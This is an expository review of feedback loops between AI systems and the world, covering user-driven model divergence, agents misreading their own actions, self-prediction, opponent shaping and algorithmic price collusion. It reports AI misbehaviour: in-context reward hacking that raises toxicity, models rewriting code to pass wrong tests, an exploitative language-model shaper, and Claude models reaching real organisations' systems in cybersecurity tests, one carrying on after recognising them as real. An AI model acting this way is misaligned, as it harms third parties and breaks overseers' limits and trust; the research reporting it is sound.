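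They also analysed WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions were released and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In other cases variety increased over time. A new version may attract different users or tasks, which could change the variety of messages without changing anybody's beliefs. Even a real loss of variety would not show that the remaining beliefs were false or impossible to change.

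### Models that drift apart with their users

In both of these models, everyone consults the same AI, which draws people together. Competing chatbots could have the opposite effect if people with different politics chose different ones. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for this. Politics must affect which model people choose, each model must change in response to feedback from its own users, and the resulting differences must affect which model people choose next.

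Törnberg and colleagues rely on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans for evidence that politics affects which chatbot people choose. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers.

To test the effect of feedback, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on feedback from simulated users, whose preferences followed Democrats' and Republicans' answers to Pew surveys. One copy received feedback from a group that was 90% Democratic and the other from a group that was 90% Republican. The researchers chose this extreme split to find out whether the effect could occur at all. They then tested both copies on 160 new questions that sharply divide Democrats and Republicans, and repeated the experiment five times for each of three models.

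| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% |

In all 15 runs, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. Qwen's two copies also diverged on subjects that the researchers had left out of the training, though this was less consistent for the other models. Some of the disagreement may be random, and the researchers did not measure how much by training two copies separately on the same mix of feedback. With weaker training, the copies disagreed much less, on 3% of questions for Qwen and 4% for Mistral.

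In a separate test on a smaller model, pooling the feedback greatly reduced disagreement. When each copy learned only from its own group, the two disagreed on 31.9% of questions. Disagreement fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of that feedback with feedback from the whole population, reaching 3.8% when both copies drew on the same population. They ran this test only once. A parallel test included the same condition without pooling and found 26.9% disagreement, so results can vary by about five points between runs, which is much less than the drop from pooling.

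Törnberg and colleagues combined the two effects in a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. In each round, users choose a model close to their own politics, and each model then moves towards the average view of its users. Each model is also pulled back towards a neutral position, much as regularisation limits a retrained prediction. Let η be the strength of the users' pull and λ the strength of the neutral pull. A model whose audience stays fixed settles η/(η + λ) of the way from neutral to that audience's average view. This is 83% with the simulation's usual values of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, and 50% if λ is raised to 0.05.

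With the usual values, small initial differences between the models grew, and each attracted a more one-sided audience. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users, most of the divergence disappeared. Whether the simulated models drift apart also depends on how clearly people notice political differences between them. The choices people made in the earlier experiment are consistent with both outcomes, so they don't show which is more realistic.

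No one outside the companies knows how far they keep each model's feedback separate or balance it before training. No one has tested how the trained differences affect people's next choice, either. The earlier experiment showed that people choose among existing chatbots partly by politics, but those chatbots also differ in reputation and quality. Törnberg and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between the two trained copies without telling them which is which.

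## Do language-model agents recognise the results of their own actions?

Language-model agents do not reliably recognise the results of their own actions. An agent works from a text that contains both its own earlier output and everything else it has read, and it can mistake that output for independent evidence. Models that reason before answering avoid some of these mistakes, but they still predict their own behaviour poorly, and in 2026 some of them mistook real computer systems for part of a test.

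### When a model's own action looks like evidence

A language model learns by predicting how texts continue. Developers can train a model in the same way on records of an expert at work, then let it act by choosing whatever the expert would probably do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method can fail even if the model predicts the expert perfectly.

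Their example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so a model that sees the expert open box 1 can work out where the prize is:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert opens box 1 in each of the two possible worlds. Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. The expert opens each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been just as certain about box 2. But the model was equally likely to open box 1 in both worlds, so the right calculation is

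P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The first calculation *conditions* on the action, treating it as evidence about its causes. The second treats the action as an *intervention*, written "do", which has effects but provides no evidence about what came before it. Unlike the airline in the earlier example, which misread the results of its actions, this model makes an error that concerns the action itself and occurs before any result arrives.

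Bad results may not correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Its estimate of the chance that machine 3 is the best one changes as follows:

| Treatment of its own action | At the start | After choosing machine 3 | After winning nothing |
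|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Intervening | 20% | 20% | 8% |

A model that conditions is more confident in machine 3 after losing on it than before playing. In one of the paper's three 20-round runs with conditioning, the model played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won only 5 of the 20. In another, it settled on a different bad machine. All three runs with intervention settled on the best machine.

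The remedy is to have the model choose its own actions during training and then have the expert show what the right action would have been. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, while its predictions of what happens next are trained in the usual way. The model then learns from what its actions lead to and not from having chosen them.

This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Recordings are not enough, because they do not show what would have followed if the model takes a different action from the recorded one. More recordings do not help, since another one that starts with the model's action may come from a different hidden situation. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem. They noted that the error disappears if the model can see everything the expert knew, and is small if its observations reveal most of it.

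### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A transcript full of errors usually comes from someone who makes errors, so a model that continues its own transcript as if it were any other text might make more errors once that transcript contains some. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found such an effect with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

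Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so errors carried over from earlier totals do not explain the lower accuracy.

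Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reason before answering were not. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the same pattern within the Qwen3 family, where turning on the thinking mode removes the effect. So a model that can set its past errors aside may not do so when it answers immediately. Sinha and colleagues think the effect comes from training models to predict likely continuations, which is close to Ortega and colleagues' explanation. The experiment does not isolate that cause, because a record full of wrong totals could confuse a model in other ways.

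### Revising output in response to feedback

Agents also read how the world responded to their actions. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this creates a feedback loop within a single deployment, without retraining. In one of their examples, an agent writes Twitter posts to attract engagement. It looks at its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. They called this *in-context reward hacking*, where an agent improves on its stated goal but makes something else worse.

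An agent like this may understand its influence and correctly predict that controversy attracts replies. A better model of its own effects would not help in that case, because its goal does not account for toxicity. The loop can also run between two models. According to a survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), when one model repeatedly revises its work to get better grades from another model, the grades can keep rising while the real quality falls.

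Later models still have a version of the problem. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write a program, see one test it failed, and revise it. They deliberately made some of the tests wrong. In one example from the paper, a model's first program passes every correct test, including 16 hidden ones, and fails only the two wrong ones. The model then changes the program to satisfy a wrong test, and the new version fails most of the hidden tests. Both open-weight and proprietary models abandoned correct programs in this way, sometimes by writing the wrong answer into the code.

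Here the goal is sound but the feedback is false, so the model needs to keep its earlier work instead of accepting each new result. Chen and colleagues reduced the behaviour, but did not eliminate it, by training models on records that included wrong test results.

### How well models predict their own behaviour

To foresee its influence, an agent has to predict its own actions as well as how others will react. Researchers have tested how well language models do the first of these. In *Looking Inward*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on 30,000 questions about their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second letter of the answer would be, or whether the model would choose the option that brought in more money. The models had to reply without reasoning first.

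Before training, they did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then compared each trained model with a different model that they had trained on the same facts about it:

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

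The advantage appears in both directions, so it cannot be due to one model being more capable. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that contained no questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so they had partly followed the change.

The advantage held only for short, simple outputs. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or how long an answer would be. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better, at 76.5%. The training did not make models better at coordinating with copies of themselves either.

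Researchers also dispute what the advantage means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that the advantage may come from differences between the two models, since a model that learned from other data may be poorly suited to predicting this one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but does not take this as evidence that they are aware of their own processing. An accurate prediction would be useful to an agent that has to foresee its influence, whatever the source of that accuracy.

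Newer tests give conflicting results on whether models without special training predict themselves better than other models predict them. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that on average they do, with a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 to predict immediately which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were.

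*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can forecast behaviour that developers would want to know about, such as how often they lie or abandon a correct answer under pressure. Across nine sets of tests, it compared the forecasts of 12 models (counting three twice, with and without reasoning) with their measured behaviour, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The models scored 0.04 when given only a description of the situation and 0.24 when shown the exact test questions, but they did just as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general". The average of other models' forecasts about themselves matched a model's behaviour better (0.35) than that model's own forecast did. Models also gave estimates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents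 in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the two kinds of test might differ because a model produces its answer to one prompt in the same computation that can report on it, whereas no single computation represents its rate of lying across hundreds of situations. Even so, models can sometimes describe a general habit. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on insecure code stated that the code it wrote was insecure, without having been trained to say so.

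Training a model to predict its own behaviour can create a feedback loop. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models' forecasts partly described how they had behaved before training. A correct forecast would have to be a fixed point, meaning that it stays true after the model is trained to make it. The shift in behaviour is not always large enough to matter. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models with small updates and found no significant benefit from remeasuring their behaviour during training.

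Zeng and colleagues also give an example of models that lack the relevant self-knowledge. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved an arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. When shown both versions and asked whether the change would alter their answer, both models answered no. Training made three smaller models better at such predictions, but a Qwen model could still predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could.

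All these tests concern a model's output. None requires the model to predict how people or other systems will respond, so they cover only half of what an agent needs to know about its influence.

### Taking real systems for simulated ones

An agent can predict its actions correctly and still be wrong about whether they affect the real world. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to the company, the models were told in their prompts that the setting was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found the three incidents, which involved six runs, by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

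The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and never reconsidered. When real automated systems reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise. An internal research model also began by treating its targets as simulated, but stopped when it worked out that one of them was unrelated to the test. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

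Mythos 5 had a suitable rule about real systems but applied it to the wrong setting. Clearer evidence might have stopped it, and Anthropic thinks a prompt listing which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether. Opus 4.7 had the correct information about its targets but did not act on what it had recognised, so more accurate information about its surroundings would not have been enough.

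This interpretation relies on the models' written reasoning, which can be incomplete. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models used hints planted in a question but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Anthropic also cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The model that stopped was the newest of the three, but it stopped in a single run, in a different scenario from the others.

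## What happens when learning agents treat one another as fixed?

When learning agents treat one another as fixed, each adapts to behaviour that is about to change, partly because of its own actions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this usually leaves both agents worse off than if they had cooperated. Sellers that learn to set prices this way can instead keep them above the competitive level, at their customers' expense.

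An environment is *stationary* if the same action always has the same range of consequences. An environment that contains other learners is not stationary, because each agent's behaviour is part of the data the others learn from. The two rival navigation services in the earlier example both made wrong forecasts because each changed its advice while assuming that the other would not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of learning retrospective, since an agent does more of whatever worked in the past. Prospective learning would adapt to a predicted future in which the other agents have changed too. Training a retrospective learner for longer does not solve the problem, because the other agents also have longer to change.

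### Why independent learners stop cooperating

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs for the agent:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Agent defects | 0 | −2 |

Defecting raises the agent's score by 1 point in that round and lowers the co-player's by 2, whatever the co-player does. Two agents each get −1 per round if both always cooperate and −2 if both always defect.

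If the game repeats, cooperating can earn an agent more points than defecting, provided the co-player reciprocates. The strategy *tit-for-tat* reciprocates by cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. More generally, suppose the co-player's chance of cooperating is higher by r after the agent cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating then loses the agent 1 point now and gains it 2r points on average in the next round, so it increases the agent's total only if r is above 0.5.

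Agents that start with random policies seldom react to each other that strongly, so each learns to defect more often. Each also learns to stop returning the other's cooperation, because returning it loses points, and this removes any reason the other had to cooperate. Both agents correctly learn the best response to the co-player they have met so far, but they don't account for how their own policies affect what the co-player will learn next.

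### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster and colleagues added this effect to the learning rule. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total payoffs, which depend on both policies. A *naive learner* changes its parameters by a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, while holding the co-player's parameters still:

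change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁,

where δ sets the size of the step. If the co-player learns in the same way with step size η, its next change will be

Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

An agent that uses learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) tries to maximise its payoff after the co-player has taken this step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step, that payoff is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

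The agent then differentiates this expression with respect to θ₁, counting the effect of θ₁ on Δθ₂. The result is the LOLA update:

change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The part before the plus sign is the naive update. In the part after it, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent gains if the co-player's parameters rise, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how much the agent's own parameters change the direction of the co-player's learning. An agent that only predicted the co-player's next policy and prepared a response would treat Δθ₂ as given, so it would not have this extra term. (Foerster and colleagues ignore the effect of θ₁ on ∂V₁/∂θ₂, to concentrate on the co-player's learning.)

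A simplified game shows how the terms work. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability c. Agent 1 cooperates with probability r after agent 2 has cooperated, and never after it has defected. Their average payoffs per round are

V₁ = −2 + 2c − rc and V₂ = −2 + 2rc − c.

Let r be 0.4 and c be 0.5. Agent 2's payoff changes by 2r − 1 = −0.2 for each unit of c, so agent 2 learns to defect. Agent 1's payoff changes by −c = −0.5 for each unit of r, so a naive agent 1 would return cooperation less often, and both would end up defecting.

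With LOLA, agent 1 also counts η × (2 − r) × 2. It gains 2 − r for each unit that c rises, and each unit of r raises agent 2's incentive to cooperate by 2. If η is 0.5, this term is 1.6, which outweighs the −0.5. Agent 1 therefore returns cooperation more often, and once r passes 0.5, agent 2 starts learning to cooperate. If agent 2 learned at a tenth of that speed, the term would be only 0.16, too small to outweigh the −0.5, and cooperation would collapse. LOLA undervalues influence that takes many steps to work because it accounts for only the next step.

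In the full game, Foerster and colleagues measured these average payoffs per round:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat. A naive learner also did better against LOLA than against another naive learner, although LOLA gained more. These agents could calculate the slopes of the payoffs exactly. When they had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, LOLA pairs had an average payoff of −1.17.

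LOLA's advantage shrinks when agents cannot see each other's parameters. In a two-agent grid game, an agent scored a point for any coin it picked up, but if the coin was the other agent's colour, the other agent lost 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to infer them from behaviour.

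### Shaping language models

Researchers call LOLA and its successors *opponent shaping*, because an agent tries to influence what its co-player learns. Like LOLA, *LOQA* (2024) builds in an assumption about how the co-player learns, but it assumes Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each available action. In other methods, the agent discovers its influence by trial and error. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted the trial-and-error approach to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025).

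They trained two copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, to play repeated games. The co-player was a naive learner that updated its policy after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after 100 rounds, so its total reward included the results of several changes in the co-player. Its prompt also contained a running count of past outcomes. The payoffs here are on a different scale, on which mutual defection gives each player 1 point:

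| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded most for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt stag together, but hunting hare is safer. Naive pairs settled on hare in 90% of runs, whereas the shaper consistently led its co-player to hunt stag. Giving a naive learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect, so the shaper's extra information alone cannot explain the results.

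The experiment used one small model and games with two options and single-word moves. It also required a co-player that kept training on the interaction, so it shows that a language model can learn to shape another one, but not that deployed models already do.

### Exploitation and mutual shaping

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the co-player could have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting, but the shaper led it to cooperate while earning almost nothing. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and finally stopped cooperating almost entirely.

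The simplified game shows why influence over learning makes such exploitation possible. Agent 2 learns to cooperate whenever r is above 0.5, so agent 1 does not have to reciprocate every time. If r is 0.6 and agent 2 always cooperates, agent 1 averages −0.6, which is better than under full cooperation, while agent 2 averages −1.8, which is only slightly better than under mutual defection. Being able to shape others does not make an agent cooperative, and in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment, the same training method left the co-player with 0.10 or 2.86, depending on whether mutual cooperation earned the shaper its highest reward.

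Foerster and colleagues tested whether an agent could exploit LOLA by assuming that its co-player used LOLA and looking one level further ahead. This agent averaged −1.17 against a LOLA agent, which averaged −1.14, so both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents. That removes one reason for an arms race, but the test covered only agents that learn by taking small steps in the direction that increases their payoff. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an agent that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

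Another objection is that LOLA assumes a naive co-player, which is false when both agents use it. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt to the other's influence. LOLA's extra term can be nonzero even at an outcome from which neither naive learner would move. Two LOLA agents may therefore move away from a stable outcome, each expecting the other to follow.

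*COLA* tries to remove the mismatch between how agents expect each other to learn and how they actually learn. An agent that assumes its co-player uses LOLA, rather than learning naively, is still wrong if the co-player makes the same assumption. Meulemans and colleagues argue that later shaping methods often have the same flaw, and propose agents that also predict their own behaviour and can reason from their similarity to others. Garcia Segura and colleagues' method does not need an explicit formula for the co-player's learning, but they tested it only against naive learners, so its behaviour against another shaper is unknown.

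### Pricing algorithms that ignore their rivals

Cooperation between sellers can harm everyone who buys from them. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each one sells 60 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. If each seller chooses the best price given the other's, both charge $20. If they acted as a joint monopoly, both would charge $30. The seller's profits at these two prices form a prisoner's dilemma:

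| | Rival charges $20 | Rival charges $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges $20 | $800 | $1,000 |
| Seller charges $30 | $600 | $900 |

Mutual defection here is ordinary competition, and customers benefit from it. Two shaping algorithms that learned tit-for-tat could keep both prices at $30. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that some pricing algorithms do learn tit-for-tat, while others reach high prices through statistical mistakes.

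Hansen, Misra and Pai studied such a mistake in *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021). Their sellers' algorithms experiment with prices and learn from the results, but ignore what rivals charge. Suppose each seller in the example tries $20 and $30 equally often. If the two sellers experiment independently, each earns an average of $900 at $20 and $750 at $30, so it correctly prefers $20. If they always try the same price at the same time, each earns $800 at $20 and $900 at $30. Each then prefers $30, because it attributes the customers it gained from its rival's higher price to its own price.

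The sellers' price experiments can become synchronized without any communication. Each algorithm chooses its next price from its past results, so two similar algorithms with the same results choose the same price, which gives them the same results again. Random variation in demand disrupts this pattern by giving the sellers different results. Hansen and colleagues found that prices settled at the competitive level when this variation was large compared with the effect of a price change, and at higher levels when it was small, sometimes reaching the joint-monopoly level.

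The same error can arise when a seller fits a demand curve. The appendix to Hansen and colleagues' paper uses a linear demand equation like the one above, in which a seller that cannot observe its rival's price cannot tell that price's effect from random variation. Suppose the rival's price tends to rise by κ dollars whenever the seller's own price rises by one. The seller's sales then fall by 2 − κ units instead of 2, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. If both sellers act on this estimate, they settle on a price of 60/(3 − κ):

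| κ | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $800 |
| 0.5 | $24 | $864 |
| 1 | $30 | $900 |

As in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the sellers' own behaviour determines which wrong belief fits the data best. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that the error can arise even if the sellers experiment independently at first, because their prices can become correlated once they start acting on their estimates. For example, if both sellers began with high prices and then cut them, each seller's data on high prices would come from periods when its rival's prices were also high. In the paper's simulations, high prices persisted when sellers had different products and costs.

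The effect on prices depends on the algorithm and on how many sellers use it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found high prices when sellers used an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which favours options that could plausibly turn out best. The other algorithms it tested led to competitive prices. Prices fell towards the competitive level as more sellers using the upper-confidence-bound algorithm joined the market. In simulations with ten sellers, where some used this algorithm and the rest used a competitive one, prices stayed high only if most sellers used the upper-confidence-bound algorithm.

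*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes two studies of real markets. One found that German petrol stations' margins rose in local two-firm markets after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The other found price changes on Amazon consistent with sellers avoiding competition without an explicit agreement. Either learned tit-for-tat or correlated experiments could explain the petrol finding, since each requires two algorithms.

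The explanation matters because the remedies differ. A seller that added its rival's price to its demand model would correct the statistical mistake and see that it could earn $1,000 by undercutting a rival that charged $30. But if it also modelled how its rival would respond, it might keep its price high.

### Several models that share one population

Prediction models can also affect one another through the people they make predictions about. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the distribution map to n models, so that player i receives data from Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ). Its examples include mapping apps whose forecasts jointly determine travel times, and universities whose applicants tailor their applications to several admission rules at once.

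Retraining that settles for one model may not settle for two. Suppose two firms forecast the same outcome, which is

outcome = 1 + 0.6 × (firm A's forecast) + 0.6 × (firm B's forecast).

If B's forecast stays at 0 while A retrains, A's forecasts approach 2.5, as in the earlier example with one model. If both firms start at 0 and retrain together, each new forecast is 1 + 1.2 × the last one, so the forecasts grow without limit, as the single model's did when the system had memory. A firm that tested only its own influence would find it weak enough to conclude that retraining is safe.

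Narang and colleagues prove that joint retraining converges to a single stable outcome if

√(Σᵢ (εᵢβᵢ/γ)²) < 1.

The symbols have the same roles as in the earlier condition for one model, except that εᵢ now measures how sensitive player i's data are to a change in all the models together. In the example, the left-hand side is 1.2.

An equilibrium can mean two different things here:

- In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce, so retraining changes none of them.
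- In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player could reduce its error by deploying a different model, counting the effect on its data but holding the other players' models fixed.

The slope of a player's error with respect to its own parameters has two parts, the change in its error on the current data and the change caused by the data shifting in response. A performatively stable equilibrium requires only the first part to be zero, while a Nash equilibrium requires the sum of the two to be zero. Neither definition accounts for how one player's model affects what the others learn, so even players in a Nash equilibrium treat one another's models as fixed.

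Stable equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria because players can reach them through ordinary retraining. To reach a Nash equilibrium, players need to know how their own models change the data. Narang and colleagues propose that players learn this by adding small random changes to their decisions, much as the airline could learn the effect of its discounts by closing them at random. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability results to settings where several players use algorithms that update as data arrive.

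Narang and colleagues compared the two equilibria in a simulation of competition between Uber and Lyft, based on ride data from 11 locations in Boston. They assumed that a 50% price increase would cut demand by 75%, so the results illustrate the theory and do not measure the real market. The platforms' combined revenue was slightly higher at the Nash equilibrium than at the stable one. It was highest when the simulation maximised the platforms' joint payoff. The researchers call this benchmark the social optimum, although it leaves out passengers.

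In another test, at least one platform knew exactly how its own prices affected demand but ignored the effect of its rival's prices. Both platforms then earned less than at the Nash equilibrium. When both ignored their rival, prices in most locations were also lower than at the equilibrium, because the platforms overlooked the extra customers who arrive when a rival charges more. Hansen and colleagues' sellers charged too much instead, because they had to estimate their customers' response from past sales, and correlated prices made that response look weaker than it was.

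## Will a predictor that accounts for its influence steer people?

A predictor that accounts for its influence is likely to steer people if its training rewards the results of steering. It can often make smaller errors by pushing events towards an outcome that is easier to predict than by announcing a forecast that comes true. Training rewards this when it selects forecasts by the errors they lead to, but not when it only refits forecasts to what happened. In experiments, systems have learned to steer simulated users, though this is weaker evidence about real users.

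### When a forecast can come true

Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability P, and people's reactions then make its probability R(P). The forecast is a fixed point if R(P) = P. R(P) cannot be lower than P when P is 0, or higher than P when P is 1, so if R has no jumps, the two must be equal for some P from 0 to 1. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once. Herbert Simon applied the same theorem to election polls that year.

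Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that public prediction is hard mainly for the same reasons as private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that their forecaster must know R, the way the outcome depends on the published forecast, including how far people will believe it. If R(P) = 0.3 + 0.5P, a forecast of 0.6 comes true. If people respond half as strongly, R(P) = 0.3 + 0.25P, and only a forecast of 0.4 comes true.

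There may also be no correct forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version in principle.

Some events have several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

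R(P) = P − 1.5 × (P − 0.1)(P − 0.6)(P − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate, although depositors would much prefer 10%. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the latest probability, the forecast would end up at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above.

Other events have no fixed point because people react to a threshold. Suppose a school gives extra help to every student whose forecast chance of dropping out is above 50%. Among students with identical records, 60% drop out without help and 20% with it. If the forecast for these students is above 50%, they get help and 20% drop out. If it is 50% or lower, they get no help and 60% drop out, so no single forecast can match the outcome.

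### Accurate forecasts that are no use

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can get round both problems. They do not need to know how people will react, and the reaction can have jumps, provided the forecaster may choose at random between forecasts. His standard of accuracy is

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c on a chosen list,

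where x is a person's features, p is the forecast and y is the outcome. A test that always equals 1 checks whether forecasts are right on average. A test that equals 1 for girls and 0 for boys checks whether they are right for girls.

One suitable method forecasts for one person at a time. For each new person, it adds up its past errors on similar people who received similar forecasts, and looks for a forecast at which those errors cancel out. If forecasts near 30% have been too low and forecasts near 70% too high, it chooses a forecast in between. After n people, it stops learning and randomly picks one of the n rules it has tried for each new person.

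The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 tests, Perdomo's bound guarantees an error of at most 0.05, with 95% confidence, after about 177,000 people. This is a worst-case figure, so fewer people may be enough. The proof assumes that forecasts change outcomes but not features, and that people always react to the same forecast in the same way.

In the school example, such a forecaster could forecast a dropout risk just below 50% for three quarters of the students and just above 50% for the rest. Then 60% of the first group and 20% of the second drop out, which averages to 50% across all students. The forecasts pass the tests in Perdomo's guarantee for this method, because those tests vary smoothly with the forecast and so cannot distinguish 49.9% from 50.1%.

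But these forecasts are useless to the school, which ends up giving help at random. If the predictor forecast 51% for everyone, its forecasts would be far too high, but everyone would get help and only 20% would drop out.

In an example from Perdomo, the forecast that is right on average predicts individual outcomes poorly. The event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. Choosing randomly between 50% and a slightly higher forecast is right on average, but the expected squared error is about 0.25, no better than when forecasting a coin toss. If the forecaster announces 0%, the event happens 1% of the time and the expected squared error is 0.01.

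Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such a setting has to steer. But a forecast of 100% also has an error of 0.01, so a forecaster scored only on accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other, even if the event is somebody's death. Perdomo notes that developers can include the outcome itself in the score. The forecaster would then have a reason to prevent the death, but steering would be its assigned task.

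### Why scoring accuracy can reward steering

In the example where R(P) = 0.3 + 0.5P, the expected squared error has two parts:

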